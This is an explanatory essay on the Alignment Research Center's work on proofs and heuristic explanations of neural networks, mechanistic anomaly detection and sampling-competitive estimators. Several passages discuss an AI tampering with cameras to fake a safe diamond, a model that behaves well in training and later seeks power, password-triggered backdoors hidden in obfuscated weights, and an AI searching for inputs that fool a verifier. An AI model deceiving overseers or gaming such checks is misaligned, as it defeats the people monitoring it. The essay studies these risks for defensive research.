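The simplified inputs contain at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. Gross and colleagues prove that if the network is right on all the simplified versions of an input, it is right on the input itself. This makes the proof about four million times shorter. But if the network fails on one simplified version, the proof has to count the original input as a failure, even if the network gets it right.

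Bounding the parts separately loses much more. Suppose one part of a network adds 5 to the score of a wrong answer when the last number is even and subtracts 5 when it is odd, and another part does the reverse. The two always cancel, but separate bounds show only that each part can add 5, so they have to allow for a total of 10. The trick in the table avoids some of this loss by moving the predictable part of one term into the other before bounding what is left.

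The networks compute attention by multiplying several matrices together. The product is very close to a simple pattern, with a main component about 620 times as large as the next, so replacing the product with this pattern causes only a small error. But a shorter proof is supposed to avoid the work of multiplying the matrices. When Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix first and assumed that the leftover errors combined in the worst possible way, their bound on the total error was orders of magnitude too large, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up.

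Some of the results were encouraging. For networks that read 20 numbers, running every input would take roughly a billion trillion times the computation used to train the language model GPT-3. The proof with simplified inputs took less than two minutes and guaranteed 88.4%. So understanding a network can make a proof practical when running every input is not. Gross and colleagues leave open whether this will work for larger models, which they think depends largely on whether people can understand those models well enough.

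### Why ARC gave up on proofs

ARC published its own conclusions from the project in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024). ARC regards provable guarantees for large networks as unworkable in the long run, because a proof has to account for every way the parts of a network might interact, including interactions unrelated to the behaviour in question. Each of these interactions adds an error term, which the proof must count at its worst-case value.

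A proof that the incidental interactions are noise that averages out would help, but mathematicians find it very hard to prove that something lacks structure. The digits of π look random, and about a tenth of the digits computed so far are zeros, but nobody has proved that this continues for ever. There is no known reason for π to favour or avoid zeros, but a proof would have to exclude every possible reason, including those nobody has thought of. ARC gives other examples, such as the output of a cryptographic hash function (a program that scrambles data) and the spread of a gas through a room.

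This is a judgement about feasibility, not a theorem. Gross and colleagues studied one small design, and better techniques could tighten their bounds. AI provers might well find cleverer proofs than people can, but they are still limited by the length of the shortest possible proof.

People are confident, even without a proof, that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros. They treat the digits as random and would change their minds if someone found a pattern. ARC wants to reason about neural networks in the same way. A heuristic argument starts by assuming there is no structure, adjusts for any structure that somebody has pointed out, and gives a best guess.

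### The presumption of independence

Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, state the default as a rule. If P(A) and P(B) are the probabilities of two events, and nothing is known about how the events are related, then

> P(A and B) ≈ P(A) · P(B).

Anyone who later notices a connection should revise the estimate.

ARC's main example is the number of twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. There are 78,498 primes below one million, so about 7.85% of the numbers up to that point are prime. (For numbers up to N, the share is roughly 1 / ln N.) If x being prime had nothing to do with x + 2 being prime, both would be prime for 7.85% × 7.85%, or about 0.62%, of the values of x, which gives about 6,160 pairs.

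But the two are related. Every prime except 2 is odd, and if x is odd, so is x + 2. This doubles the chance that x + 2 is prime and raises the estimate to about 12,320. Divisibility by 3 lowers the estimate, because if 3 does not divide x, it divides x + 2 half the time instead of a third of the time. Correcting for 3, 5, 7 and all larger primes brings the estimate down to about 8,140, compared with the true number of 8,169.

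This estimate does not assume that unseen cases resemble seen ones, because nobody had to look at any twin primes to get it. The observation about odd numbers was correct, but it moved the estimate further from the truth before the estimate improved. Christiano and colleagues expect correct observations to do this sometimes, however good the method.

The same rule fails badly for pairs of primes that differ by 1. It again predicts about 6,160 pairs below a million, and it gives a probability of 1 that there are infinitely many. But the only such pair is 2 and 3, because one of any two neighbouring numbers is even. The probability of 1 accounts for bad luck but not for overlooked connections. A valid proof doesn't have this weakness, and people who use heuristic arguments can reduce it only by searching hard for such connections.

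To make this kind of reasoning precise, Christiano and colleagues compare it with checking a proof. A proof checker can't settle a statement without a valid proof or disproof, but a heuristic estimator always returns a best guess for a quantity, given any number of heuristic arguments, including none. The estimator has to accept several arguments at once because one may raise the estimate and another lower it.

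They would like an estimator to have these properties:

- It gives the correct value for a constant, and its estimate for a sum is the sum of its estimates.
- Once someone supplies a proof that a quantity is at least 0, the estimate is never below 0.
- Repeated, rearranged or irrelevant arguments make no difference.
- Unless some argument connects two quantities, the estimate for their product is the product of the estimates.

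An obvious candidate, an estimator that returns the midpoint of whatever range someone has proved, fails these requirements. Suppose A and B are each 0 or 1, and nobody can prove anything more about them. The estimator gives 1/2 for A·B, whereas treating A and B as independent would give 1/4. It also gives 1/2 for each of A·(1 − B), (1 − A)·B and (1 − A)·(1 − B). These four estimates add up to 2, although the quantities themselves always add up to 1. In 2022, Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator that had all the properties they wanted.

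### A heuristic estimate for the same kind of network

For a single network, a researcher can work out the steps of an estimate by hand, without a general estimator. *max of k Heuristic Estimator* (Wu, 2024) does this for a network that finds the largest of ten numbers. Suppose the largest is 40. Wu uses the network's weights to calculate how much attention 40 might get and how much a typical smaller number might get. Wu then treats the attention scores of the nine smaller numbers as independent and combines them into a rough distribution for the score of each possible answer, which gives an estimate of the probability that the network assigns to 40. Repeating the calculation for every possible largest number and averaging the results gives an estimate for the whole network.

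The estimate was 0.99992, and the measured value was 0.99990. For networks of the same size, the proof with simplified inputs guaranteed an average accuracy of only 91.4%, about eight percentage points too low. The comparison is not quite fair, because Wu used one especially well-trained network and lists without repeated numbers, and he estimated the average probability the network assigned to the right answer rather than its accuracy.

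Wu then made 100 damaged copies of the network by adding random noise to its weights. For these, the estimate was about 2.5 percentage points too high on average. Unlike a proved bound, which may be disappointingly low but is never too high, a heuristic estimate can err in this dangerous direction, and nothing in the estimate itself shows when it has.

The two parts that always cancel show why. Someone who assumes the parts are independent would estimate that together they add 10 to the wrong answer's score a quarter of the time, subtract 10 a quarter of the time, and cancel otherwise. Until somebody points out the connection, the estimate has the right average but too large a spread, which makes the network look less reliable than it is. If the two parts always reinforced each other, the same assumption would make the network look more reliable than it is.

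### Surprise accounting

Since a heuristic argument cannot be valid in the way that a proof is, ARC needs another way to tell a good explanation from a bad one. Its proposal, surprise accounting, measures how surprising a behaviour still is once someone has the explanation. An event of probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits, so a fair coin landing heads has a surprise of one bit. The explanation itself also counts, because an explanation with enough arbitrary details could fit anything:

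> total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation.

ARC's worked example is a circuit with eight inputs, each TRUE or FALSE. The top half uses AND and OR gates to combine the inputs in pairs, then combines the results in pairs until one value is left. NOT gates reverse some of the values. The bottom half does the same with the same inputs and its own gates. A final OR gate combines the outputs of the two halves. The gates look random, but the circuit outputs TRUE whatever the inputs are.

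There are 2⁸ = 256 possible inputs. With no explanation, we treat each output as a fair coin toss, so getting TRUE on all 256 has a surprise of 256 bits.

**The last gate is an OR.** An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three quarters of the time. Specifying that the gate is an OR instead of an AND takes 1 bit. The remaining surprise is 256 · log₂(1/0.75), or about 106.25 bits, so the total is about 107.25 bits.

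**The NOT gates follow a pattern.** Each of the eight inputs enters one half, top or bottom, through a NOT gate and the other half without one. At every later step, the two halves have NOT gates in the same places. There are 15 pairs of corresponding places, and the two places in each pair could have been the same or different, so the pattern counts as 15 bits.

The values that enter the two halves are therefore opposites, with a correlation of −1. At each later step, if two matching gates are of different kinds, their outputs are still opposites, and if they are of the same kind, the relation disappears on average. As long as nobody has noticed which gates match, the correlation halves at each step, to −0.5, −0.25 and finally −0.125. This raises the chance that the last gate outputs TRUE from 0.75 to 0.75 + 0.25 · 0.125 = 0.78125. The remaining surprise is about 91.17 bits and the explanation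 now adds 16, for a total of 107.17. The pattern reduces the surprise by barely more than it adds to the explanation.

**The AND and OR gates follow a pattern too.** Wherever the top half has an AND gate, the bottom half has an OR gate, and vice versa. Describing this pattern adds another 7 bits, one for each pair of gates. Because "not (A and B)" is the same as "not A, or not B", the bottom half computes the opposite of the top half. One half is therefore always TRUE, and so is the output. No surprise remains, and the total is 23 bits.

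| Explanation | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| Last gate | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Last gate and NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| All gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

No better explanation exists, because ARC built the circuit by choosing the top half at random, copying it with everything reversed, and joining the halves with an OR gate. The best explanation is a proof in this case, but it need not be in general. For a hash function, ARC expects that the best anyone can do is treat the output as random.

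A search algorithm could in principle try out explanations of a network and keep whatever lowered the total surprise. That would require exact rules for how much surprise each part of an explanation adds, but ARC later described surprise accounting as an informal framework with many missing details. Wu had not done the full accounting for his estimate, but strongly suspected it would exceed the surprise budget.

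### An explanation of the diamond

ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) set out a plan for using such explanations on ELK. The plan starts with trusted episodes, in which the predicted footage shows a diamond and the diamond really is there. The footage in these episodes has specific regularities. Millions of pixels form the image of a diamond, different cameras show it consistently, and it looks the same from one moment to the next. Something in the predictor's computation produces these regularities, and a heuristic argument could explain how.

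Suppose the predictor simulates physics in detail. The explanation for why the diamond looks the same in every frame might be that its atoms keep a stable arrangement and so reflect light in the same way. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the predicted footage looks the same, but this explanation no longer applies because the arrangement of atoms was not stable. The image stays the same because the robber copied the diamond's appearance. If the robber tampers with the camera instead, a different part of the explanation fails, because the light in the image does not come from the diamond.

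ARC calls detecting such cases mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD). Ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs, while MAD looks for inputs that the model handles in an unusual way, whether or not the inputs themselves look unusual.

MAD is attractive for ELK because nobody has to define what it means for the predictor to know about the theft, or translate its concepts into human ones. The explanation can be about atoms, or about something that no person would recognise as a concept. People only have to supply trusted episodes. A reporter trained on the same episodes could turn out to be a human simulator, because training tests only its answers. MAD would also use how the predictor arrived at the picture. But the owner would learn less from MAD than from an honest reporter. She would learn that the diamond is on camera for an unusual reason, but she could not ask what it was.

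The trusted episodes may not be perfectly clean, and the predictor may give tampering some small probability even in clean ones. A complete explanation of the footage could therefore include tampering. ARC deals with this by choosing a small number ε that is larger than any share tampering could have, and considering every part of the explanation that still accounts for at least 1 − ε of the effect. An invented example shows how this works. Suppose the diamond appears on camera for four reasons, with these shares:

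| Reason | Share of trusted episodes |
|---|---|
| Nobody tried to steal it | 90% |
| A locked door stopped the thief | 9.95% |
| A power cut made the thief give up | 0.04% |
| Someone tampered with the camera | 0.01% |

Let ε be 0.05%. A partial explanation must cover at least 99.95% of the episodes, so it has to include the first two reasons but can omit the other two. The system flags a new case if any permitted partial explanation fails to cover it. It accepts a case in which a locked door stops the thief and flags one in which someone tampers with the camera. It also flags the power cut, although the diamond is safe, because nobody has told it which rare reasons are harmless. Lowering ε to 0.02% would prevent this false alarm. ARC expects such false alarms to be mild and manageable.

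The method also depends on what counts as part of an explanation. A partial explanation can leave out one reason from a list, but not any individual case at will. Otherwise, some partial explanation would always omit the new case, and the system would flag everything.

### Good plans that work in unusual ways

ARC also described a worse kind of false alarm. Suppose nobody attempted a robbery in any trusted episode. Later a thief breaks in, and the AI system stops him with a clever new defence. The diamond appears on camera because it is safe, but the reason it is safe never occurred in the trusted episodes. MAD might flag the defence just as it would flag tampering. This is a serious drawback, because people want a capable system partly for plans they could not have devised themselves.

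ARC's suggested remedy uses a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. In the trusted episodes, the camera and the plate agree because both respond to the diamond, and this is still true when a clever defence keeps the diamond in place. If a thief tampers with both sensors, they agree because of the tampering. So the system could accept a new explanation for the diamond's safety, as long as the agreement between the sensors still has its usual cause. ARC thought this looked plausible for simple kinds of explanation, but mostly put the idea aside until it had a better account of explanations in general.

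David Matolcsi, who worked on these questions at ARC until January 2025, later published a series of critical posts, which ARC recommends to readers interested in the objections. In one of his examples, a robber sends a swarm of nanobots to steal the diamond, and the AI system builds its own swarm to shoot them down. He doubts that any rule would treat this as the usual reason for the diamond to be there and still count tampering as unusual. He expected constant false alarms, even when a robber brought an unfamiliar type of drill, while his colleagues thought it would take something more outlandish to trigger one. He conceded that the disagreement might have little substance until someone had an algorithm to argue about.

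Matolcsi also describes a later idea for distinguishing tampering from honest protection. If the system carries out only half of an honest plan, the thief may get the diamond, but the cameras will still agree. If it only half-completes a plan to tamper with the cameras, one camera may show a diamond and another an empty pedestal. The system could therefore use the predictor to see what would happen if it left out parts of a plan, and reject the plan if the cameras would ever disagree.

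Matolcsi likes the idea but doubts that it is enough. A system that hired someone to tamper with all the cameras might not produce any half-finished tampering. And if the robber also attacks the cameras, half of an honest plan would protect only some of them, so the honest plan would be rejected. ARC acknowledged this second weakness and had no solution. ARC hoped to leave out parts of the explanation instead of parts of the plan, but Matolcsi never understood how that would work. The explanation of an honest success might include the fact that gravity is constant, and he could not say what the cameras would show if that fact were left out.

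Matolcsi is no more hopeful about an easier version of the problem, in which people have a slow, trusted model and want to detect when a faster model departs from it. This version leaves no doubt about what counts as an anomaly. But the slow model might choose chess moves by searching every possible continuation, while the fast one relies on learned patterns. The two would often choose the same move, and he cannot imagine how anyone would match the steps of one with those of the other to explain why.

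ARC also hoped that MAD would catch a model that behaves well in training and turns against people later. ARC reasoned that in training the model's answers vary with its beliefs while its decision to be honest stays fixed, whereas later the answers vary with its strategy. Matolcsi replies that such a model might always have been acting for the same reason, to gain power in the long run, so a betrayal would have the same explanation as its good behavior in training.

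One of Christiano's former colleagues replied that false alarms were among the objections that worried them most, although Christiano still seemed to think ARC could resolve them. The colleague also thought a formal theory of heuristic arguments would probably be useful even if this application failed, much as a complete understanding of how networks work would be.

### Whether "knows" has really gone

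Another objection is that the explanation of the trusted episodes might involve a concept in the predictor that matches object permanence in ordinary cases but differs from it in a few strange ones. In those strange cases, the usual explanation could still apply even though the diamond was gone.

Christiano replied that the system can still flag the theft even if some explanation covers both the theft and the trusted episodes. It needs only one adequate explanation of the trusted episodes that does not cover the theft. He asked for a specific counterexample, in which the predictor's concepts could be as strange as anyone liked, describing what was happening in the vault, how the predictor represented it, and why every adequate explanation of the trusted episodes would also cover the theft. He had not found one and tentatively believed that none existed.

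He also stated the philosophical claim that the plan depends on: if every small heuristic argument that explains the model's behaviour in the trusted episodes also applies to a new case, then the model does not know that anything strange is happening there. So MAD can run without a definition of "knows", but anyone who claims that it solves ELK has to defend this connection between knowledge and explanation. One critic complained that ARC had defined the problem away. Christiano disagreed, noting that several steps of the plan could fail, including the search for explanations. It is hard to say more without a precise definition of an explanation, because a proposed counterexample has to show what every adequate explanation would cover.

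### Finding the explanations

ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* divided the work on ELK into three tasks: defining heuristic arguments, finding them for important behaviours, and checking whether a particular case falls under one. ARC considered the second task the most likely to fail, because it had no simple reason to think that finding these arguments was feasible.

Progress so far has been on very small models. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters, trained on tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. ARC discusses three of these networks in detail, and fully understands the smallest of the three but not the largest.

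Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he describes the plan as two bets. The first is that everything a computation does has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. This is close to what ARC calls the no-coincidence principle. The second is that finding an explanation is not much harder than training the network, and he gives this less than even odds. He puts ARC's chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%. He still believes that an explanation of a behaviour would help people train models according to its causes, which is the idea behind MAD. But he has spent little time on this recently because he expects finding explanations to be the bottleneck.

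His colleague Mike Winer, speaking only for himself, writes more bluntly in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) that nobody has turned the hope behind MAD into "a mathematically well-defined conjecture", let alone found serious evidence for it. He cannot explain how it would work and doesn't think anyone else at ARC can. Many of his colleagues remain optimistic, but ARC has mostly put work on MAD on hold. This is a more basic obstacle to checking an AI-written solution along these lines than a missing proof, because there is no agreed statement to prove or to estimate.

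Winer lists MAD as an optional part of ARC's current plan. Researchers would watch a network as it trains, record the structure it acquires, and use this to estimate how often it would do something catastrophic, ideally at least as accurately as by testing it on random inputs. They would then train the network to lower the estimate. The plan requires a mathematical definition of which outcomes are good, which Winer considers the most neglected part of ARC's work. In the SmartVault, the definition would have to distinguish a safe diamond from a convincing picture of one. Winer suggests that MAD might help with that if it works.

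## Whether a heuristic argument can be checked like a proof

Lean can establish that a proof is valid even if the reader does not understand it and has no reason to trust its author. If ARC is right that nobody can prove much about large networks, heuristic arguments would need a similar check, especially if AI systems write them. ARC's *Research update* (2024), which summarises a paper on how heuristic estimators should behave, describes an estimator as a generalised proof checker, and like a proof checker, an estimator does not search for arguments itself.

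The comparison is useful, but most of the pieces exist only on the proof side.

| Proof checking | Heuristic estimation | What exists for heuristic estimation today |
|---|---|---|
| A formal statement | A formal expression with a numerical value | Lean can express both |
| A proof in a formal language | Arguments in a formal language | No general language for arguments |
| A checker | An estimator | Estimators for particular problems |
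| Soundness and completeness | Conditions on good estimates | Several conditions, which don't yet rule out bad estimators |
| "Accept" or "reject" | A best guess | A number that a machine can test only if it can find the true value another way |

ARC's simplest example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102, …, √120. Before anyone computes a root, the best guess for each digit is 4.5, so the estimate is 90. An argument here is the computation of one digit. The digit for √101 is 5, which raises the estimate to 90.5, and the digit for √102 is 4, which brings it back to 90. Given all twenty digits, the estimator returns the exact sum, 78.

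A machine could check each of these arguments, but correct arguments can make an estimate worse, as with the twin primes, and an author could exploit this. Suppose the author supplies only the digits for √104, √110, √114 and √116, which are 9, 8, 8 and 9. All four are correct, but they raise the estimate to 106, much further from the true value. A valid proof can't mislead like this, because new facts never make a proved statement false. A rival could supply the missing digits, but in a harder problem they would first have to notice what was missing.

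### Conditions on a good estimator

A correct estimator can give a wrong answer, so ARC has tried to define what makes an estimator correct. It has kept two of its conditions from 2022, which it calls linearity (the estimate for a sum is the sum of the estimates) and respect for proofs (given a proof that a quantity is at least 0, the estimate is also at least 0).

Some estimators satisfy both conditions, but some of those still give unreasonable answers. An author could therefore prove in Lean that an estimator meets both conditions without showing that its estimates are good. ARC left open whether any efficient estimator has all the properties from 2022.

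The 2024 work adds the principle that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If it could tell that its estimate was too low, it should already have raised it. One version of this is called iterated estimation. Write G(Y | Π) for the estimate of Y given a set of arguments Π. For any arguments Π′ that form part of a larger set Π,

> G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′).

In the example, an estimator that has seen only the digit of √101 gives 90.5. It should also give 90.5 as its estimate of what it will say after seeing the digit of √102. A related condition, error orthogonality, requires that estimates of other quantities don't help to predict the error either. If Π₁ and Π₂ are both parts of Π, then

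> G((Y − G(Y | Π)) · G(X | Π₁) | Π₂) = 0.

Both conditions are weak because they concern the estimator's estimates about itself. A programmer could add a special rule that detects expressions containing the estimator's own code and returns whatever number the condition requires. The estimator would then satisfy iterated estimation, but its other estimates could be as bad as before.

ARC therefore tried replacing the outer estimate with a real average over some distribution D of expressions:

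> E[(Y − G(Y | Π)) · X] = 0, with Y drawn from D.

If an estimator satisfies this condition, ARC calls it accurate with respect to X. Suppose the expressions have the form 2c₁ + 3c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are independent random numbers with mean zero. The estimator 3c₂ is right on average, but its error is 2c₁, so anyone who knows c₁ can predict the error. Adding 2c₁ to the estimator removes the error. A computer could test an estimator's accuracy on randomly drawn expressions, at least when it can compute their true values.

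The difficulty comes when the estimator has to combine several arguments. One of ARC's test problems is to estimate the average product of n normally distributed variables from their covariances. The exact answer is a sum over all the ways to pair off the variables, and 20 variables have about 650 million pairings. Some very large parts of this sum are easy to compute, and each can serve as an argument. Statisticians would normally combine two partial sums by linear regression, but ARC proved that anyone who could always compute the weights efficiently could also solve an NP-complete problem efficiently, which most computer scientists consider infeasible. ARC conjectures that no other efficient method would work either, and it has not found even an approximate one.

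ARC's second problem is estimating the permanent of a matrix, which is defined like the determinant but with every minus sign in the formula changed to a plus. The permanent of a two-by-two matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d) is ad + bc. ARC considers three estimates, which for a matrix of this size are half the product of the row sums, half the product of the column sums, and an eighth of the square of the sum of all entries. If the entries are independent standard normal numbers, regression gives these estimates weights of 0.8, 0.8 and −0.4. If a = 1 and the other entries are 0, the combined estimate is −0.05, although a matrix without negative entries can't have a negative permanent.

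Multiplying the first two estimates and dividing by the third gives 0, which is correct here. ARC thinks this is a natural way to combine them when no entry is negative, but the result does not satisfy accuracy over any natural distribution. Requiring accuracy therefore rules out an estimator that looks sensible in favor of one that doesn't. ARC gave up on using accuracy to formalize its principle and left open what should replace it.

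### The computational no-coincidence conjecture

Formalising when an argument counts as an explanation may be easier than formalising how much it should change an estimate. The no-coincidence principle, that anything very surprising in a computation has a reason, is too vague to prove. In 2025, Eric Neyman of ARC stated a precise conjecture based on it, using reversible circuits, in which every output comes from exactly one input.

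We can call a reversible circuit with 3n input bits and 3n output bits special if no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. Random circuits are almost never special. With n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and each has roughly one chance in 1,024 of producing an output that does too. We should expect about 1,024 such cases. The chance of none is about e⁻¹⁰²⁴, so if a circuit is special, there ought to be a reason.

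The computational no-coincidence conjecture is that there is a verifier V, which takes a circuit and a piece of advice π and runs in polynomial time, with two properties:

1. For every special circuit, some π of polynomial length makes V accept.
2. For 99% of random reversible circuits, no π makes V accept.

"Polynomial" means at most some fixed power of the circuit's size.

The conjecture allows V to accept reasons weaker than a proof, provided that hardly any random circuits have such a reason. A checker for Lean proofs would meet the second condition, because circuits that are not special have no valid proof that they are, and almost no random circuits are special. But it might fail the first, since some special circuits may have no short proof. The conjecture would also be very hard to refute. If every claim of this kind had a short proof (NP = coNP), V would exist, so refuting the conjecture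 would also settle whether NP = coNP, which is a famous open problem.

Someone could state this conjecture in Lean after specifying how random circuits are drawn. But even if the conjecture were proved, V would give a weaker guarantee than a proof checker, because it may accept circuits that are not special. The second condition limits these mistakes only among random circuits. An AI system trying to get a circuit approved would not choose it at random, and might search for one that V wrongly accepts.

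Applying the principle to trained networks is even harder, because nobody knows what form the advice should take. Mike Winer of ARC wrote in 2026 that his colleagues don't yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem in which the advice has to describe structure. Their best guess is that the advice should be a kind of compressed description. For AlphaZero, a network that learned board games by playing against itself, a short program containing the rules, the learning algorithm and a random seed fully determines the trained network. Running that program would mean repeating the training, so the advice might also need to include longer programs that run faster.

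### The matching sampling principle

Most of ARC's recent work has a more concrete target. *Competing with sampling*, ARC's review of its progress in 2025, starts with the problem of estimating how often a model's output would be catastrophic. Testing random inputs is slow if catastrophes are rare. Suppose an output is catastrophic only when three conditions hold together, each with a probability of one in a million, and we can tell from the model's structure that they are independent. The combined probability is 10⁻¹⁸. Random testing would take about 10¹⁸ runs to find a catastrophic output, but about three million runs are enough to estimate the three probabilities separately.

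The matching sampling principle (MSP) is ARC's conjecture that understanding of this sort can always do at least as well as sampling. Let M be a network architecture, θ its parameters, and (c, x) an input in two parts. For every architecture there is an estimator G, and for every θ there is an explanation π whose length is at most a constant times that of θ, such that three things hold for every tolerance ε > 0:

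1. G runs in time O(Time(M_θ) / ε²).
2. Its error is competitive with sampling, on average over random c:
   E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]].
3. G is mechanistic.

With ε = 0.01, G may take about as long as 10,000 runs of the network, and its average squared error must be no larger than 10,000 random samples would give. The input has two parts because in ARC's first version, which lacked c, π could contain the average output and G could copy it. An explanation of limited length can't contain the answer for every c.

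The first two requirements are ordinary mathematics, but "mechanistic" has no formal definition. Roughly, G must never assume that behaviour it hasn't seen resembles behaviour it has. Winer illustrates this with the question of whether numbers up to 2³⁰ more often have an even or an odd number of prime factors. Each number scores +1 if it has an even number and −1 if it has an odd number. If the scores of 1,000 numbers add up to 20, sampling gives an average of 20/1,000, or 0.02. A mechanistic estimator might presume that the scores it hasn't checked average zero, and give 20/2³⁰, or about 0.00000002. The two programs can examine the same randomly chosen numbers and differ only in what they divide by, so a machine can't decide whether a program is mechanistic by checking whether it uses random numbers.

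Without the third requirement, the rest would be easy to formalise, but random sampling meets the other two because they describe how well sampling performs. If G may use random numbers, the remaining statement is true and an AI system could prove it in Lean in an afternoon, but the statement has nothing to do with understanding networks.

### A formal substitute that failed

*On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) describes ARC's search for a formal property that could stand in for "mechanistic". The squared error of sampling falls in proportion to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on as the number of samples grows, and the total of these errors is infinite. The paper's stronger conjecture was that a mechanistic estimator can always achieve a finite total, which amounts to a logarithmic speedup over sampling. If this were always possible, researchers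 could have AI systems search for estimators with this property without using the word "mechanistic".

Hilton and colleagues found estimators with a finite total for several problems, including the fraction of true-or-false assignments that satisfy a random logical formula. After about six months, just before they planned to publish, an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to the general conjecture, which the team verified in Lean. Strictly, the counterexample refutes a version of the conjecture that counts how often the estimator queries a random function, and extending it to ordinary computation may require an additional assumption. The team considers the main conjecture very likely false.

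With a proof assistant, the researchers could establish that an AI system's technical argument about a safety agenda was valid without following every step, which is what supporters of machine-checked proofs hope for. They still had to understand the argument well enough to judge that it exposed a real obstacle instead of a loophole in how they had worded the conjecture. They also judged that it does not refute the MSP, a conclusion they could not have checked in Lean because the MSP has no formal statement.

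The substitute also fails to rule out quasi-Monte Carlo methods, which replace random test points with carefully spaced ones. These methods often beat sampling by the same margin but are not mechanistic, so a search for the formal property could have returned one of them instead of an explanation. Hilton and colleagues still find the property useful as a hint for AI systems, but they no longer prioritize this work. They think spending a year of researchers' time on it was a mistake, because AI systems were predictably going to be good at formal problems. They are now putting more effort into conceptual work.

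### Explanations that nobody verifies

The MSP as stated requires only that an explanation exists. ARC's "train and explain" version also requires a way to find it. A training algorithm T turns a random seed into the parameters θ, and an explaining algorithm E turns the same seed into the explanation π in roughly the time that training takes. E would run alongside T, recording each piece of structure as training adds it. This might double the compute needed for training, which ARC considers worthwhile to avoid a catastrophe.

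In this version, G doesn't check whether π is true. One of ARC's two reasons for allowing this is that the MSP already bounds the error of T, E and G together, averaged over the random seeds. As long as E is the right algorithm, its output doesn't need a separate check.

Some true explanations have no short verification. Suppose T tries many random networks and keeps one whose average output happens, by luck, to be far from what its structure suggests. E saw the selection, so it can report that luck explains the discrepancy. But E can't show this briefly, because nothing in the network's structure accounts for it, so G has to trust E's report.

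ARC also considered requiring G to work without such unverified claims. G would then need more time, because whoever chose θ may have picked the least typical of a huge number of networks. The allowed running time would become O(|θ| · Time(M_θ) / ε²), where |θ| is the length of the parameters. This is at least a billion times as long for a model with a billion parameters, and ARC doesn't expect it to be feasible.

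This is a serious difference from proof checking. A Lean user can accept a proof from an untrustworthy author because the kernel needs only the proof. Someone who uses G has to trust that E is the right algorithm, that it was applied to the real training run, and that nobody altered π afterwards. A machine-checked theorem could help with the first, if someone could state it, but the other two concern what happened on particular computers. The theorem would also bound an average over training runs, so a developer who had trained only one model could still have been unlucky.

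ARC could try to avoid this by explaining the finished network, without watching it train. Winer thinks that would fail in the worst case because of obfuscation. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so that nobody can efficiently learn anything from its code except how it responds to inputs. A network's weights are also a program. If they were scrambled this way, the network could behave well except when its input contained a secret password, and nobody could discover this by analysing the weights.

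A short explanation of the scrambled network might still exist. Whoever wrote the original program could describe what it does, but an outsider could not recover that description from the weights. ARC hopes that an observer who records each structure as it forms never has to unscramble anything. The plan would therefore need the training history, which a company that downloaded somebody else's finished model would not have.

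### Results for random networks

ARC has avoided most of these difficulties so far by working on networks with random weights. Its first problem was even simpler: given several random directions in space, find the fraction of all directions that lie within 90 degrees of every one of them. ARC's algorithm adds the given directions one at a time, replaces the result at each step with the closest polynomial of limited degree, and then computes the last polynomial's average exactly. ARC reports that the algorithm is competitive with sampling in theory and in practice.

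For random networks with many layers, ARC uses cumulant propagation. Cumulants are statistics that describe a distribution. The first is the average, the second covers variances and covariances, and later ones describe how three or more quantities vary together. The algorithm starts with the known cumulants of the inputs, uses the weights to estimate the first layer's cumulants, and continues layer by layer to the output. Keeping more cumulants makes the answer more accurate but takes longer.

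By the end of 2025, ARC had a sketch of a proof and experiments in which this approach was competitive with sampling on random networks. A paper followed in 2026. According to ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026), the methods beat sampling when the layers are wide but break down as networks get deeper. ARC has made partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer, where only the weights after that layer are trained.

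These are real results about estimation, but they don't test whether anyone can check an explanation. Random weights contain no structure for π to describe, and in ARC's account of both problems π is empty. The trained layer is the first serious case in which π isn't empty. There it consists of large tables of coefficients, which ARC believes an algorithm could learn during training.

### Checking estimates by their accuracy

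An estimator of this kind can also be tested directly by comparing its estimates with the true values. ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd did this in the White-Box Estimation Challenge of 2026. AIcrowd explains that contestants submit a program that receives the weights of a random network and estimates the average output of every neuron in its last layer. The organisers get their reference values by running each network on very many random inputs.

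The score is the mean squared error multiplied by the share of the computing budget used, and lower is better. Sampling's mean squared error is inversely proportional to the number of samples, so running fewer samples does not improve its score. A minimum on the budget factor prevents contestants from winning with a very bad estimate that uses very little computation.

The Phase 1 networks had 32 layers of 256 neurons. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the Phase 2 networks have 16 layers of 1,024 neurons, and the phase closes on 17 October 2026. In both phases, the budget was enough to run a network on about 65,000 inputs.

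In *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation*, Phase 1 entrant skye_nygaard (2026) reported a score 4.2 times better than sampling on the 50 public networks. The program runs each network on a fixed set of input points called a 5-design, which gives exactly the right average for any polynomial of degree up to five. The points are the same for every network, so choosing them requires no understanding of the weights. In that respect the method resembles quasi-Monte Carlo, and it probably isn't mechanistic in ARC's sense.

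Methods like ARC's have also done well. 504aldo's *Everything we tried* describes a Phase 2 entry that ranked about tenth on the public leaderboard, using cumulants up to the third order and about a quarter of the budget. It also lists 25 ideas that didn't help. These are entrants' own accounts of public scores, and the prizes depend on a rerun with new networks, so neither result is final.

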